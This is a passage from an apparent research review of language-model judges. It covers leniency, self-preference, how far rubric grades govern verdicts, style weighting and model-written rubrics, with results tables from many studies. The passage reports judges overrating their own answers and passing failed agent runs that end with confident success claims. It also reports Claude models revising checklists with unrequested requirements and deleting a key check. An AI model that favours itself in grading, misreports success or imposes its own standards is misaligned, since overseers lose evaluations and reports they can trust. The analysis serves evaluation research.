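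A low halo in such a base model would mean little. Suppose a judge's general impression of a text is typically off by 1 point, and each grade also has its own random error of about 3 points. The correlation between the errors in two grades is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If alignment cuts the random error to 1 point, the correlation rises to 0.50, even though the general impression affects the grades as much as before. To show that alignment strengthens halo, researchers would need to measure the shared error in points as well as the correlation.

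## Leniency and self-preference on pass/fail criteria

Many rubrics have the judge mark each criterion as "met" or "not met". The judge can then err in only two ways, by passing a criterion that the answer fails or by failing one that the answer meets. Most language-model judges make the first error more often, a tendency called leniency. Some make it even more often when grading their own answers, which is a form of self-preference.

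### Feedback on faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how lenient language models are when they judge programming feedback. They had 14 models write comments on the mistakes in 366 Python programs by high-school students. Human experts marked the comments from six of these models as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that isn't in the program. All 14 models then judged the comments.

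Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges. These misses have little effect on overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that recognised 96% of the valid comments and 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, while a program that marked every comment valid would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also recognised the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

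Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias", though they define it only by the two rates. A judge that can't spot errors would produce the same rates even if it had no bias toward agreeing. The invalid comments came from capable models, so many were probably plausible. And when more than nine comments in ten are valid, a judge that passes the doubtful ones will be right most of the time.

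### The effect on rubric totals

Suppose an answer truly meets a share s of its criteria, all worth the same. The judge passes met criteria at rate t and rejects unmet ones at rate n. On average, the reported share is

$$r = st + (1-s)(1-n) = (1-n) + s\,(t+n-1)$$

so the gap between two answers shrinks by the factor t + n − 1. With t = 0.96 and n = 0.25, the factor is 0.21. True shares of 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.855 and 0.918, and a gap of 0.3 shrinks to 0.063. Even an answer that meets no criteria gets 0.75. These numbers are only an illustration, because the two rates come from programming feedback and a judge's rates on another rubric could be quite different.

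The result resembles score concentration but may have a different cause, because a judge's totals can fall in a narrow range even when the judge doesn't favour any particular number.

If the two rates are the same for every answer, leniency preserves the order of the average scores, but it can still reverse individual comparisons. For example, if one answer meets eight of a rubric's ten criteria, another meets five, and the judge's errors are independent, then at the rates above the better answer gets the higher total only 53% of the time. The two tie 27% of the time, and the worse answer wins 19% of the time.

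A strict judge can compress the range of scores just as much as a lenient one. If t were 0.25 and n were 0.96, the factor would again be 0.21, and every average would fall between 0.04 and 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro's factor is 0.37, so it separates good work from bad nearly twice as well as the lenient judge with a factor of 0.21, even though it rejects more valid comments.

Criteria that deduct points can help to distinguish a judge that is too ready to answer "met" from one that favours the answer. The first raises the total on ordinary criteria but lowers it on penalties. The second raises it on both, because it wrongly marks ordinary criteria as met and penalties as not met.

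### Two corrections

Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst single judge underestimated one model's share by 17.6 percentage points (75.2% instead of 92.8%), so leniency didn't cause that error. A majority vote of the 14 judges reduced the largest error to 4.8 points, after the researchers repaired many of the verdicts that didn't follow the required format. But the majority caught only 19.2% of invalid comments, because the judges tended to miss the same ones.

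A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, worked better. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments, kept 95.5% of valid ones and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. Setting this threshold required human labels.

The 2.8 points make the veto look better than it is, because its mistakes nearly cancel in the total. At the rates above, it wrongly rejects about 4% of all comments and wrongly passes about 5%. A student would still see over two-thirds of the invalid comments.

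The second correction uses the same formula as the rubric calculation. For each pair of comment-writing model and judge, it uses only how often the judge said "valid". From these 196 pass rates, a regression estimates the 14 models' true shares of valid comments and each judge's two rates. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can mean either good comments or a lenient judge. With human labels for one model's comments, it matched the best voting method, and with labels for five models' comments, its error fell to 1.2 points.

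When the paper describes that last result as a twofold improvement over the veto, it is comparing an average error with a maximum. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 points are an average of errors on single models, while the veto's 2.8 points are the largest of six errors.

Solving the formula for s could correct a rubric total, but dividing by 0.21 makes random error nearly five times as large. The correction also assumes that a judge's two rates don't depend on who wrote the answer, an assumption that self-preference would violate.

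### Lenient and strict judges

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's actions and reasoning, then gave one verdict on the whole run, success or failure. Human annotators had established the correct verdicts. A harder set contained 284 of the runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. The last two columns below apply the factor t + n − 1 to the reported rates.

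| Judge | Successes passed | Failures caught | Factor, all runs | Factor, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 0.65 | 0.08 |

Most of the 27 judges were lenient, and wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were strict. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 erred in opposite directions but had almost the same factor, so they were about equally poor at separating successful runs from failed ones.

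GPT-5.2's rates imply about 45 wrongly accepted runs and 119 wrongly rejected ones, so the paper can't be right that accepting an incomplete task is the leading error of every judge.

Much of the leniency seems to come from judges relying on the agent's own account. Removing the text record changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than repeating the same request did. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass.

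Judges of mathematical answers also vary in whether they err towards leniency or strictness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such judges, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised reward model tested on different data, passed 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Sometimes a judge looks lenient only because of where the pass mark is set. In *ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), experts and GPT-4.1-mini rated how fully answers to research questions covered each rubric item, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"). The experts rated 12.3% of items completely covered and GPT-4.1-mini rated 26.0% that way, yet their average ratings differed by only 0.11. GPT-4.1-mini used the extremes of the scale more than the experts did, so it wasn't simply more generous. But if only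 "completely covered" counted as a pass, its pass rate would be more than double the experts'. The benchmark uses that pass mark when it reports that its best system fully addresses less than 11% of the items asking for a particular citation, so even that low figure may be too high.

### Measuring self-preference on each criterion

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 12 models both to write answers and to judge them. For each writer G, they took only the criteria that its answers failed and counted how often judge J marked them as met. This false-pass rate is O(J, G). A high rate on a judge's own answers may only mean that it is lenient with everyone, so they divided it by the judge's average rate for writers from other model families:

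$$\text{self-preference ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{mean of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated writers } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench asks for working programs, and the researchers turned 5,685 of its tests into criteria. The judge had to read each program and decide whether it would pass each test.

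| Judge | IFEval: own failures passed | IFEval: others' | IFEval: ratio | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed | LiveCodeBench: others' | LiveCodeBench: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 24.1% | 18.5% | 1.30 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
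| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the paper reports only two as statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 wrong passes out of 32. The ratio is also capped for lenient judges. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of other models' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 however much it favoured itself.

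The LiveCodeBench results are stronger, with ratios significantly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is partly misleading, though. GPT-5 writes good programs, so its failures tend to be subtle and harder to spot than those of weaker models. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B.

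These figures are still far above 1, but they are less certain than the paper's intervals suggest. The paper calculates those intervals as if each test were independent, but one bug can make a program fail dozens of tests, and a judge that misses the bug may get all of them wrong.

A high ratio doesn't prove favouritism, either. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it will write a program that solves the wrong problem, and the same misreading may lead it to pass that program as a judge. It would make this mistake even if it couldn't identify the code's author.

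Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This is consistent with favouritism, but the programs a judge recognises may also be the ones that contain its typical mistakes.

### Self-preference on medical criteria

HealthBench has no program that checks whether an answer meets a criterion, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large judges, one from each model family, as the reference. They subtracted each judge's average leniency, then compared the score the judge gave each model with that model's reference score. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6.

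The paper describes a clear pattern of judges overrating their own answers, but five of the 12 slightly underrated theirs. Other capable judges also overrated GPT-5's answers, though by less than GPT-5 did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored them 1.9 points above the reference.

Leniency can look like bias against a rival in these results. The seven judges with the highest false-pass rates all underrated GPT-5, the best writer, by 3 to 13 points. The squeezing effect would produce this pattern, because it lowers the scores of good answers and raises those of weak ones relative to a judge's average.

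The two Llama 4 judges were exceptions on HealthBench, where they showed no strong self-preference. Their ratios were 0.71 and 0.80, so they were less likely to pass their own failures than other models'. On code, the same judges had ratios of 1.34 and 1.17, so they were more likely to pass their own.

The reference panel includes a member of every judge's family, which probably hides some self-preference. When the researchers removed the judge's own family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

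In a regression on 211,872 verdicts, judging its own answer raised a model's odds of overestimation most on criteria tagged with the theme of communication, by a factor of 6.5 compared with untagged criteria. The interval runs from 1.1 to 38, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The factor was about 2.1 for emergency referrals and for global health, and only 1.08 for penalties compared with ordinary criteria.

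HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it assesses, such as accuracy, completeness or communication quality. These labels made no detectable difference to self-preference, and the large effect comes from the theme tags. The paper's claim that communication criteria are worse than accuracy criteria therefore isn't well supported.

### Panels of judges and other formats

A panel of judges helps if its members don't make the same errors. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families lowered the ratio on GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no member's ratio changed significantly. The judges often wrongly passed the same criteria, and a vote can't correct an error that most members make.

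Pombal and colleagues' regression doesn't support their claim that much of the benefit comes from including accurate judges. It predicts the average of the members' individual self-preference, not the self-preference of their joint verdict, and it associates higher accuracy with more self-preference. GPT-5, for example, was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and had by far the highest ratio.

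More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference either. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every level of reasoning effort.

The study also compared grading formats on IFEval, using the nine open-weight judges. They graded criteria one at a time or all together, gave a single overall score, or chose the better of two answers. Every prompt contained the same criteria, which makes this a cleaner comparison of formats than *JudgmentBench*, where only the rubric judge saw the criteria. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, but rubric grading showed no less of it than a single overall score. The researchers suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when another is shown with it.

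When judges graded the criteria separately and overrated their own answers, 88% to 98% of these errors, depending on the judge, were ties with a better answer rather than wins over it.

Pairwise self-preference also varies in direction, with some judges favoring their own answers and others underrating them. *UDA* (2025) reports values from −38% to +90% for different judges on the same set of questions.

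*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no family bias when judges graded exam answers against a rubric. The official answer, included with the rubric, had most of the influence on the grades. This probably explains the difference from LiveCodeBench, where the judge had a precise criterion but still had to work out whether the program met it. A judge that can compare an answer with the official one needs to rely less on its own understanding of the problem.

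### Possible links to alignment

Most or all of the judges in these studies were aligned models, and no study compared a judge with its base version, so the studies don't show whether alignment caused either bias.

Preference tuning could plausibly make a judge agreeable, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Gupta and colleagues found that aligned models usually gave in to misleading hints far more often than their base versions. They also found a weak trace of this tendency in the base models' internal activity, which alignment amplified three to five times. These results make agreeableness a reasonable hypothesis about leniency, but they don't test it, because a hint tells the model what somebody believes and a pass/fail criterion usually doesn't.

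*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as they check their own solutions. In both families, the post-trained models were more lenient, accepting more of their wrong solutions and rejecting fewer of their correct ones. The paper attributes this to reasoning post-training as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The solutions also changed along with the judge. A model that solves more problems makes mistakes that are harder to detect, which alone could make it seem more lenient.

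*From Leniency to Suspicion*, by contrast, describes a post-training recipe that made fact-checking models less lenient, although the paper concerns how much the models trust the people who post claims.

The pairwise results of Chen and colleagues are evidence against alignment as the main cause of self-preference, but nobody has repeated their test with rubric criteria.

Preference tuning might also increase leniency by changing the answers instead of the judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two model families through their training stages and measured how well language-model raters could tell whether an answer was correct. The raters got worse between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, mainly on incorrect answers. On one group of Tülu 3.1 8B's wrong answers to school maths problems, the raters' score fell from 0.717 to 0.602. An unchanged judge would probably pass more of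 those answers after DPO than before.

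## Whether the written criteria govern the verdict

Many judges grade each criterion and then give an overall verdict, instead of having a program add up the points. The verdict may not follow from the grades, and a reader cannot tell whether it does by looking at the rubric in the prompt.

### How much of the verdict the grades explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how far the written criteria govern the verdict on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considers how much each criterion should count for that question and gives an overall verdict. The judge uses the same five-step scale for each criterion and for the overall verdict, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

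The researchers used a regression to predict the verdict from the grades:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the verdict on comparison i, $f_{ij}$ is the grade on criterion j, $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge seems to give that criterion, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the grades don't explain. A second version of the model adds squares and products of the grades. Schematic adherence is the R² of the better version, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that it explains.

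Suppose there are only two criteria, and a grade or verdict is +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. A judge follows correctness on coding questions and style on poems:

| Correctness | Style | Verdict, coding | Verdict, poem | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The regression must use the same weights for all eight verdicts, so it gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. It predicts four verdicts exactly and misses the other four by 1. The squared errors add up to 4, against a total variation of 8, so adherence is 0.5. Adding squared and product terms doesn't improve the fit. This judge scores only 0.5 even though it applies a sensible rule to every question, while a judge that always followed style and ignored correctness would score 1.

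| Judge | Verdict variation unexplained | Grades the software couldn't read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

The last column matters because the software records "no preference" when it can't find a grade. DeepSeek's failure rates are almost identical for all five criteria, so all five grades were probably lost together. If the software could still read the overall verdict, it would record five ties beside a real preference, which would lower adherence. That might account for part of DeepSeek's result, but hardly for 90%, and a quarter of the variation for GPT-4o-mini is unexplained even though it had almost no failures.

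A more basic objection is that an overall verdict may rightly take account of things the criteria omit. A grader who notices a fatal fault that no criterion mentions should probably count it. These judges had instructions to consider only the five criteria, so counting such a fault would violate their instructions. But the same instructions also required them to weight the criteria according to the task, as the judge in the example does.

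Much of DeepSeek's unexplained variation looks like noise or influences from outside the rubric, rather than changes in how the judge weights the criteria. The grades in this study were highly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If that holds for single comparisons and not just for averages, it hardly matters which criterion the judge follows. Letting each of five criteria settle a fifth of the questions would then leave only about 6% of the variation unexplained, compared with 80% if the criteria were unrelated.

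The problem is no longer visible once the benchmark turns the verdicts into a ranking of models. There, the criteria explain 99.8% of the variation with the simple regression and 100% with the extended one. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ranking method hides uncertainty. It may, but averaging hundreds of verdicts removes noise anyway. The perfect fit also means little if it comes from a single set of models, because each set has 10 to 12 models and the extended regression has 21 coefficients, enough to fit any ranking.

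### Rubrics that don't settle the winner

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection about weights precise with an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B picks one way and stays within 12 words. Each meets two of the rubric's four criteria. If A's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A rubric without weights supports neither verdict, so a judge that names a winner has added its own value judgement.

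The researchers tested whether judges can withhold a verdict when told to. They gave six open-weight models a correct record of which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, but not the answers themselves. The prompt told the judge to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, the judge was to call the conflict undetermined and not count criteria. All six judges got every clear case right, but on 1,345 conflicts, the rate at which they named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral Small) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels, and that answer was always the one that won on more criteria.

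Reasoning nearly eliminated this fault. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real answers with the rule, it did not name a winner in any of 400 conflicts. Without a stated rule, it named a winner in 176 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made.

Newer judges may also follow their own grades more closely than the 2025 figures suggest. Four reasoning judges applied the same rule to pairs of chatbot answers that four people had all graded as conflicts. The judges still named winners, with GPT-6.1-sol doing so in 16 of 45 readings and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Every one of these verdicts matched the judge's own grades, so the judges disagreed with people about the grades, not about how to combine them.

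Human raters set a high standard for keeping verdicts consistent with grades. When a rater had graded one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on one, that rater's overall choice contradicted the grades in only 16 of 2,707 comparisons. The contradictions rose to 780 when Pan and colleagues replaced the rater's own grades with the average grades of three other raters. People's verdicts closely follow their own grades, at least in clear cases, but other careful graders may disagree.

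### The weight of style

A judge can also apply the written criteria but weight them strangely. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) added the same five criteria to Arena-Hard Auto and compared models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, all now old, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

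These correlations don't measure weights directly. Most models had nearly the same safety score, which limits how well safety could predict anything. Models with good style may also have been more accurate, and the style grades may reflect a halo effect.

The researchers altered the answers of one model and graded them again, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. An obnoxious, sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%. Compressing the answers as far as possible cut it by 63%, although conciseness was one of the criteria. Making the vocabulary repetitive cut it by 8%. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", cut it by only 13%.

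This is better evidence that the judge gave more weight to manner than to accuracy, but the changes weren't equally large, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual error affects only one. The judge may also have missed many of the errors, in which case the problem is its knowledge rather than how it weights the criteria. Asking the judge to find the error before grading would separate these two explanations.

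The study also examined supervised tuning and preference optimisation, but in the models being graded. During supervised tuning, larger datasets and more varied prompts did most to improve results on tests with known answers. Arena-Hard scores didn't follow that pattern. Adding DPO then changed the scores, in points, as follows:

| Supervised dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard Auto |
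|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

DPO raised the judge's ratings of the models far more than it improved their results on the other tests, and their knowledge got slightly worse. Preference tuning seems to have taught the models a style that the judge favors, which fits the style biases others have found in preference data. But the experiment didn't vary the judge's own training, so it can't show whether alignment made the judge favor that style.

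### An exam rubric with an official answer

The judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* seem to follow the written criteria much more closely. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Extra effort in answering raised scores by up to 0.143 of full marks, but extra effort in grading changed them by at most 0.006.

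The judge had less to decide when grading the exam material. An exam criterion describes what earns each mark, whereas the Arena-Hard style criterion lists varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone as desired qualities. The examiners had also fixed the points for each question. Where a rubric had several criteria, the judge scored each one and gave no separate overall verdict, so it could not apply its own weights.

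The two studies also measured different things. Judges can agree with one another without following the criteria, and the exam study suggests that the criteria had little effect. On 12 of the questions, the judges graded the answers again without the criteria and levels but with the official answer, where one existed. Agreement barely changed (0.888 compared with 0.880, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable). When the official answer was also removed, agreement fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

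The official answer mattered most where a judge couldn't work out the solution alone. Without it, the scores on a mathematics question still separated the writers as well as before, but on questions that depended on the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been. So the exam judges were reliable mainly because they could compare each answer with a correct one. Open-ended requests like those in Arena-Hard usually have no official answer, and more precise criteria might not make up for that.

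The essay results fit this explanation. The six writers' essays always scored within 0.04 of one another, even under a rubric with 26 levels. No human marked the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

### Verdicts predicted without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grade answers against criteria from HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions with their own rubrics. They then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text alone. The classifier did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8 on the standard measures, after corrections for the unequal numbers of passes and fails.

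A perfectly careful judge could produce the same result. If 90% of answers meet a criterion about polite wording and 10% meet one about the exact dose of a drug, a program that always predicts "met" for the first and "not met" for the second will be right 90% of the time. Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in difficulty could explain the association and don't claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

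Two tests measured whether the judge's verdict changed when it should. In the first, the criterion stayed the same, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases. In the second, the answer stayed the same, and the meaning of the criterion was reversed. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama.

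These results are more worrying than the classifier's, because difficulty can't explain why a judge gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not be true opposites, though the researchers checked their quality. The only judge tested was a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do much better.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift depending on which other criteria it assesses alongside it. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that small rewordings that preserve the criteria can shift verdicts on particular kinds of text while benchmark scores hold steady.

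### Criteria that models write

Developers often have a model write the rubric as well as apply it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared judges using no rubric, the judge's own rubric and a rubric written by human experts. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. The experts worked from the question alone and wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each question.

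| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Apart from DeepSeek, the judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from their own rubrics. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. Longer lists of criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

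The low scores without a human rubric partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairs. They kept pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, along with questions on which judge models had reasoned badly. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated didn't match any human criterion, and the paper calls these hallucinations. That term is too harsh, because a generated list of 15 criteria will contain many that a human list of five doesn't, and some of them may be reasonable.

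In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the assistant to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and rejects one that asks for the rate.

A judge can be given a good rubric and still reach a bad verdict. In one case, the human-written rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that answer B lacked this code but still chose B for its better explanation. Schematic adherence is meant to measure this kind of mismatch between a judge's grades and its verdict.

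An aligned model could plausibly carry its preferences into the criteria it writes. If preference tuning has trained it to favor complete, confident answers, it may list completeness as a criterion and omit honesty about missing information. The savings example fits this account, but the safety results fit it less well. Alignment usually trains models to refuse harmful requests, yet judges using model-written rubrics were right on only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, which is below chance. With human-written rubrics, they were right on 89% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to missing criteria about refusal. A model may refuse harmful requests in conversation and still not write "should refuse" when asked for a checklist, although about 80 safety pairs provide only weak support for a general claim.

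*Rubrics Carry the Standard* comes closest to testing whether the written criteria govern the verdict. In it, Claude models wrote and revised checklists for reports on the security of cloud systems. Under the paper's all-or-nothing rule, about 96% of the correct reports passed hand-written checklists, but only about 4% passed model-written ones, mostly because those checklists included requirements that weren't in the task. Switching between three judges changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

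Checklists got worse when a model revised them. Asked to review a hand-written checklist for gaps and ambiguities, the model added requirements such as advice on fixing each problem, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In a checklist that had been improved using human labels, the model deleted as "vague" the check that a report mentions every real weakness. That checklist had caught every report with an unexpected omission, but after the revision it caught between 8% and 25% of them. All three Claude models changed checklists in this way, which the paper describes as a drift towards the reviser's own standard.

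Models may add advice that nobody requested because alignment trains them to be helpful, but this is a guess. All the models that wrote criteria in these two studies were aligned, and neither study compares them with their base versions. A direct test would give a base model and its aligned version the same worked examples, have both write criteria for new questions, and use the same judge to apply both rubrics. If the base model couldn't produce usable criteria, researchers could instead compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same list of human-written and model-written criteria.

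## Comparisons and rankings with written reasons

When a judge explains its choice, readers can check the explanation, and writing it may also change the choice. *LLMs-as-Judges* claims that explanations help readers understand verdicts and make the verdicts more accurate. Later experiments support the claim about accuracy only for some judges and formats. An explanation can also be convincing without describing what determined the verdict.

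### Before the verdict, after it, or criterion by criterion

The two answers about treating a burn, introduced at the start, can illustrate three designs. Answer A is long and recommends ice, while answer B is short and safe.

| Design | What the judge might write |
|---|---|
| Reason, then verdict | "A covers more, including when to see a doctor, but it recommends ice. Verdict: B." |
| Verdict, then reason | "Verdict: A. It covers more, including when to see a doctor." |
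| A winner for each criterion | "Cooling: equal. Warning signs: A. Dressing: B. Pain relief: A. No ice: B." |

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a written reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first. When the judge names a winner for each criterion, a program can work out the overall winner from those choices.

### The most likely verdict and the average verdict

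A judge assigns a probability to every verdict it could give, and most software keeps only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares this method with taking the mean, which weights each option by its probability. In the paper's example, two stories tie under the first method because 5 is the most likely score for both. Their mean scores are 3.84 and 3.31, so one story wins under the second.

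The judges were GPT-4o and three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which specialises in judging. They scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored both answers of a pair in one reply, or chose the better answer. They did each task both with and without writing a short explanation first. The test used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

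The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, each a combination of judge, format, test set and whether the judge wrote an explanation. For single scores, nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer on 69% of those. Breaking these ties accounts for 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points, of the 7.1-point gain.

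For pairwise choices, much of the gain depends on when the software combines the results from the two answer orders. A 90% preference in one order should outweigh a conflicting 60% preference in the other, but it can't if the software has already reduced each preference to a single-letter verdict. In a test with a tie option, Llama's accuracy was 56.7% when the software took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined them, and 73.1% when it averaged the probabilities before choosing a verdict.

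Other refinements had smaller effects. Lowering an answer's score when the judge assigned a real chance to a lower score raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4%. Adding more options made pairwise choices worse. With explanations, Llama scored 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with a tie option added and 70.0% with five options.

### How a 60/40 judgement becomes firm

Suppose a judge gives A a 60% chance and B 40% before it writes anything. If it has to explain first, it may write that A is clearer and more complete, and then give A 98%. If it had argued for B, it would have given A only 3%. Averaged over many explanations, A still gets 60%, because 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60, but each single explanation leads to a firm verdict. If the judge always writes the most likely next word, as the judges in this study did when they explained, the verdict will also be the same each time.

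The lost information can change the winner. Suppose the same judge gives A 60% in one order and 10% when the answers swap places. A's average is 35%, so B wins. If explanations shift the two probabilities to 98% and 2%, the average is 50% and the answers tie.

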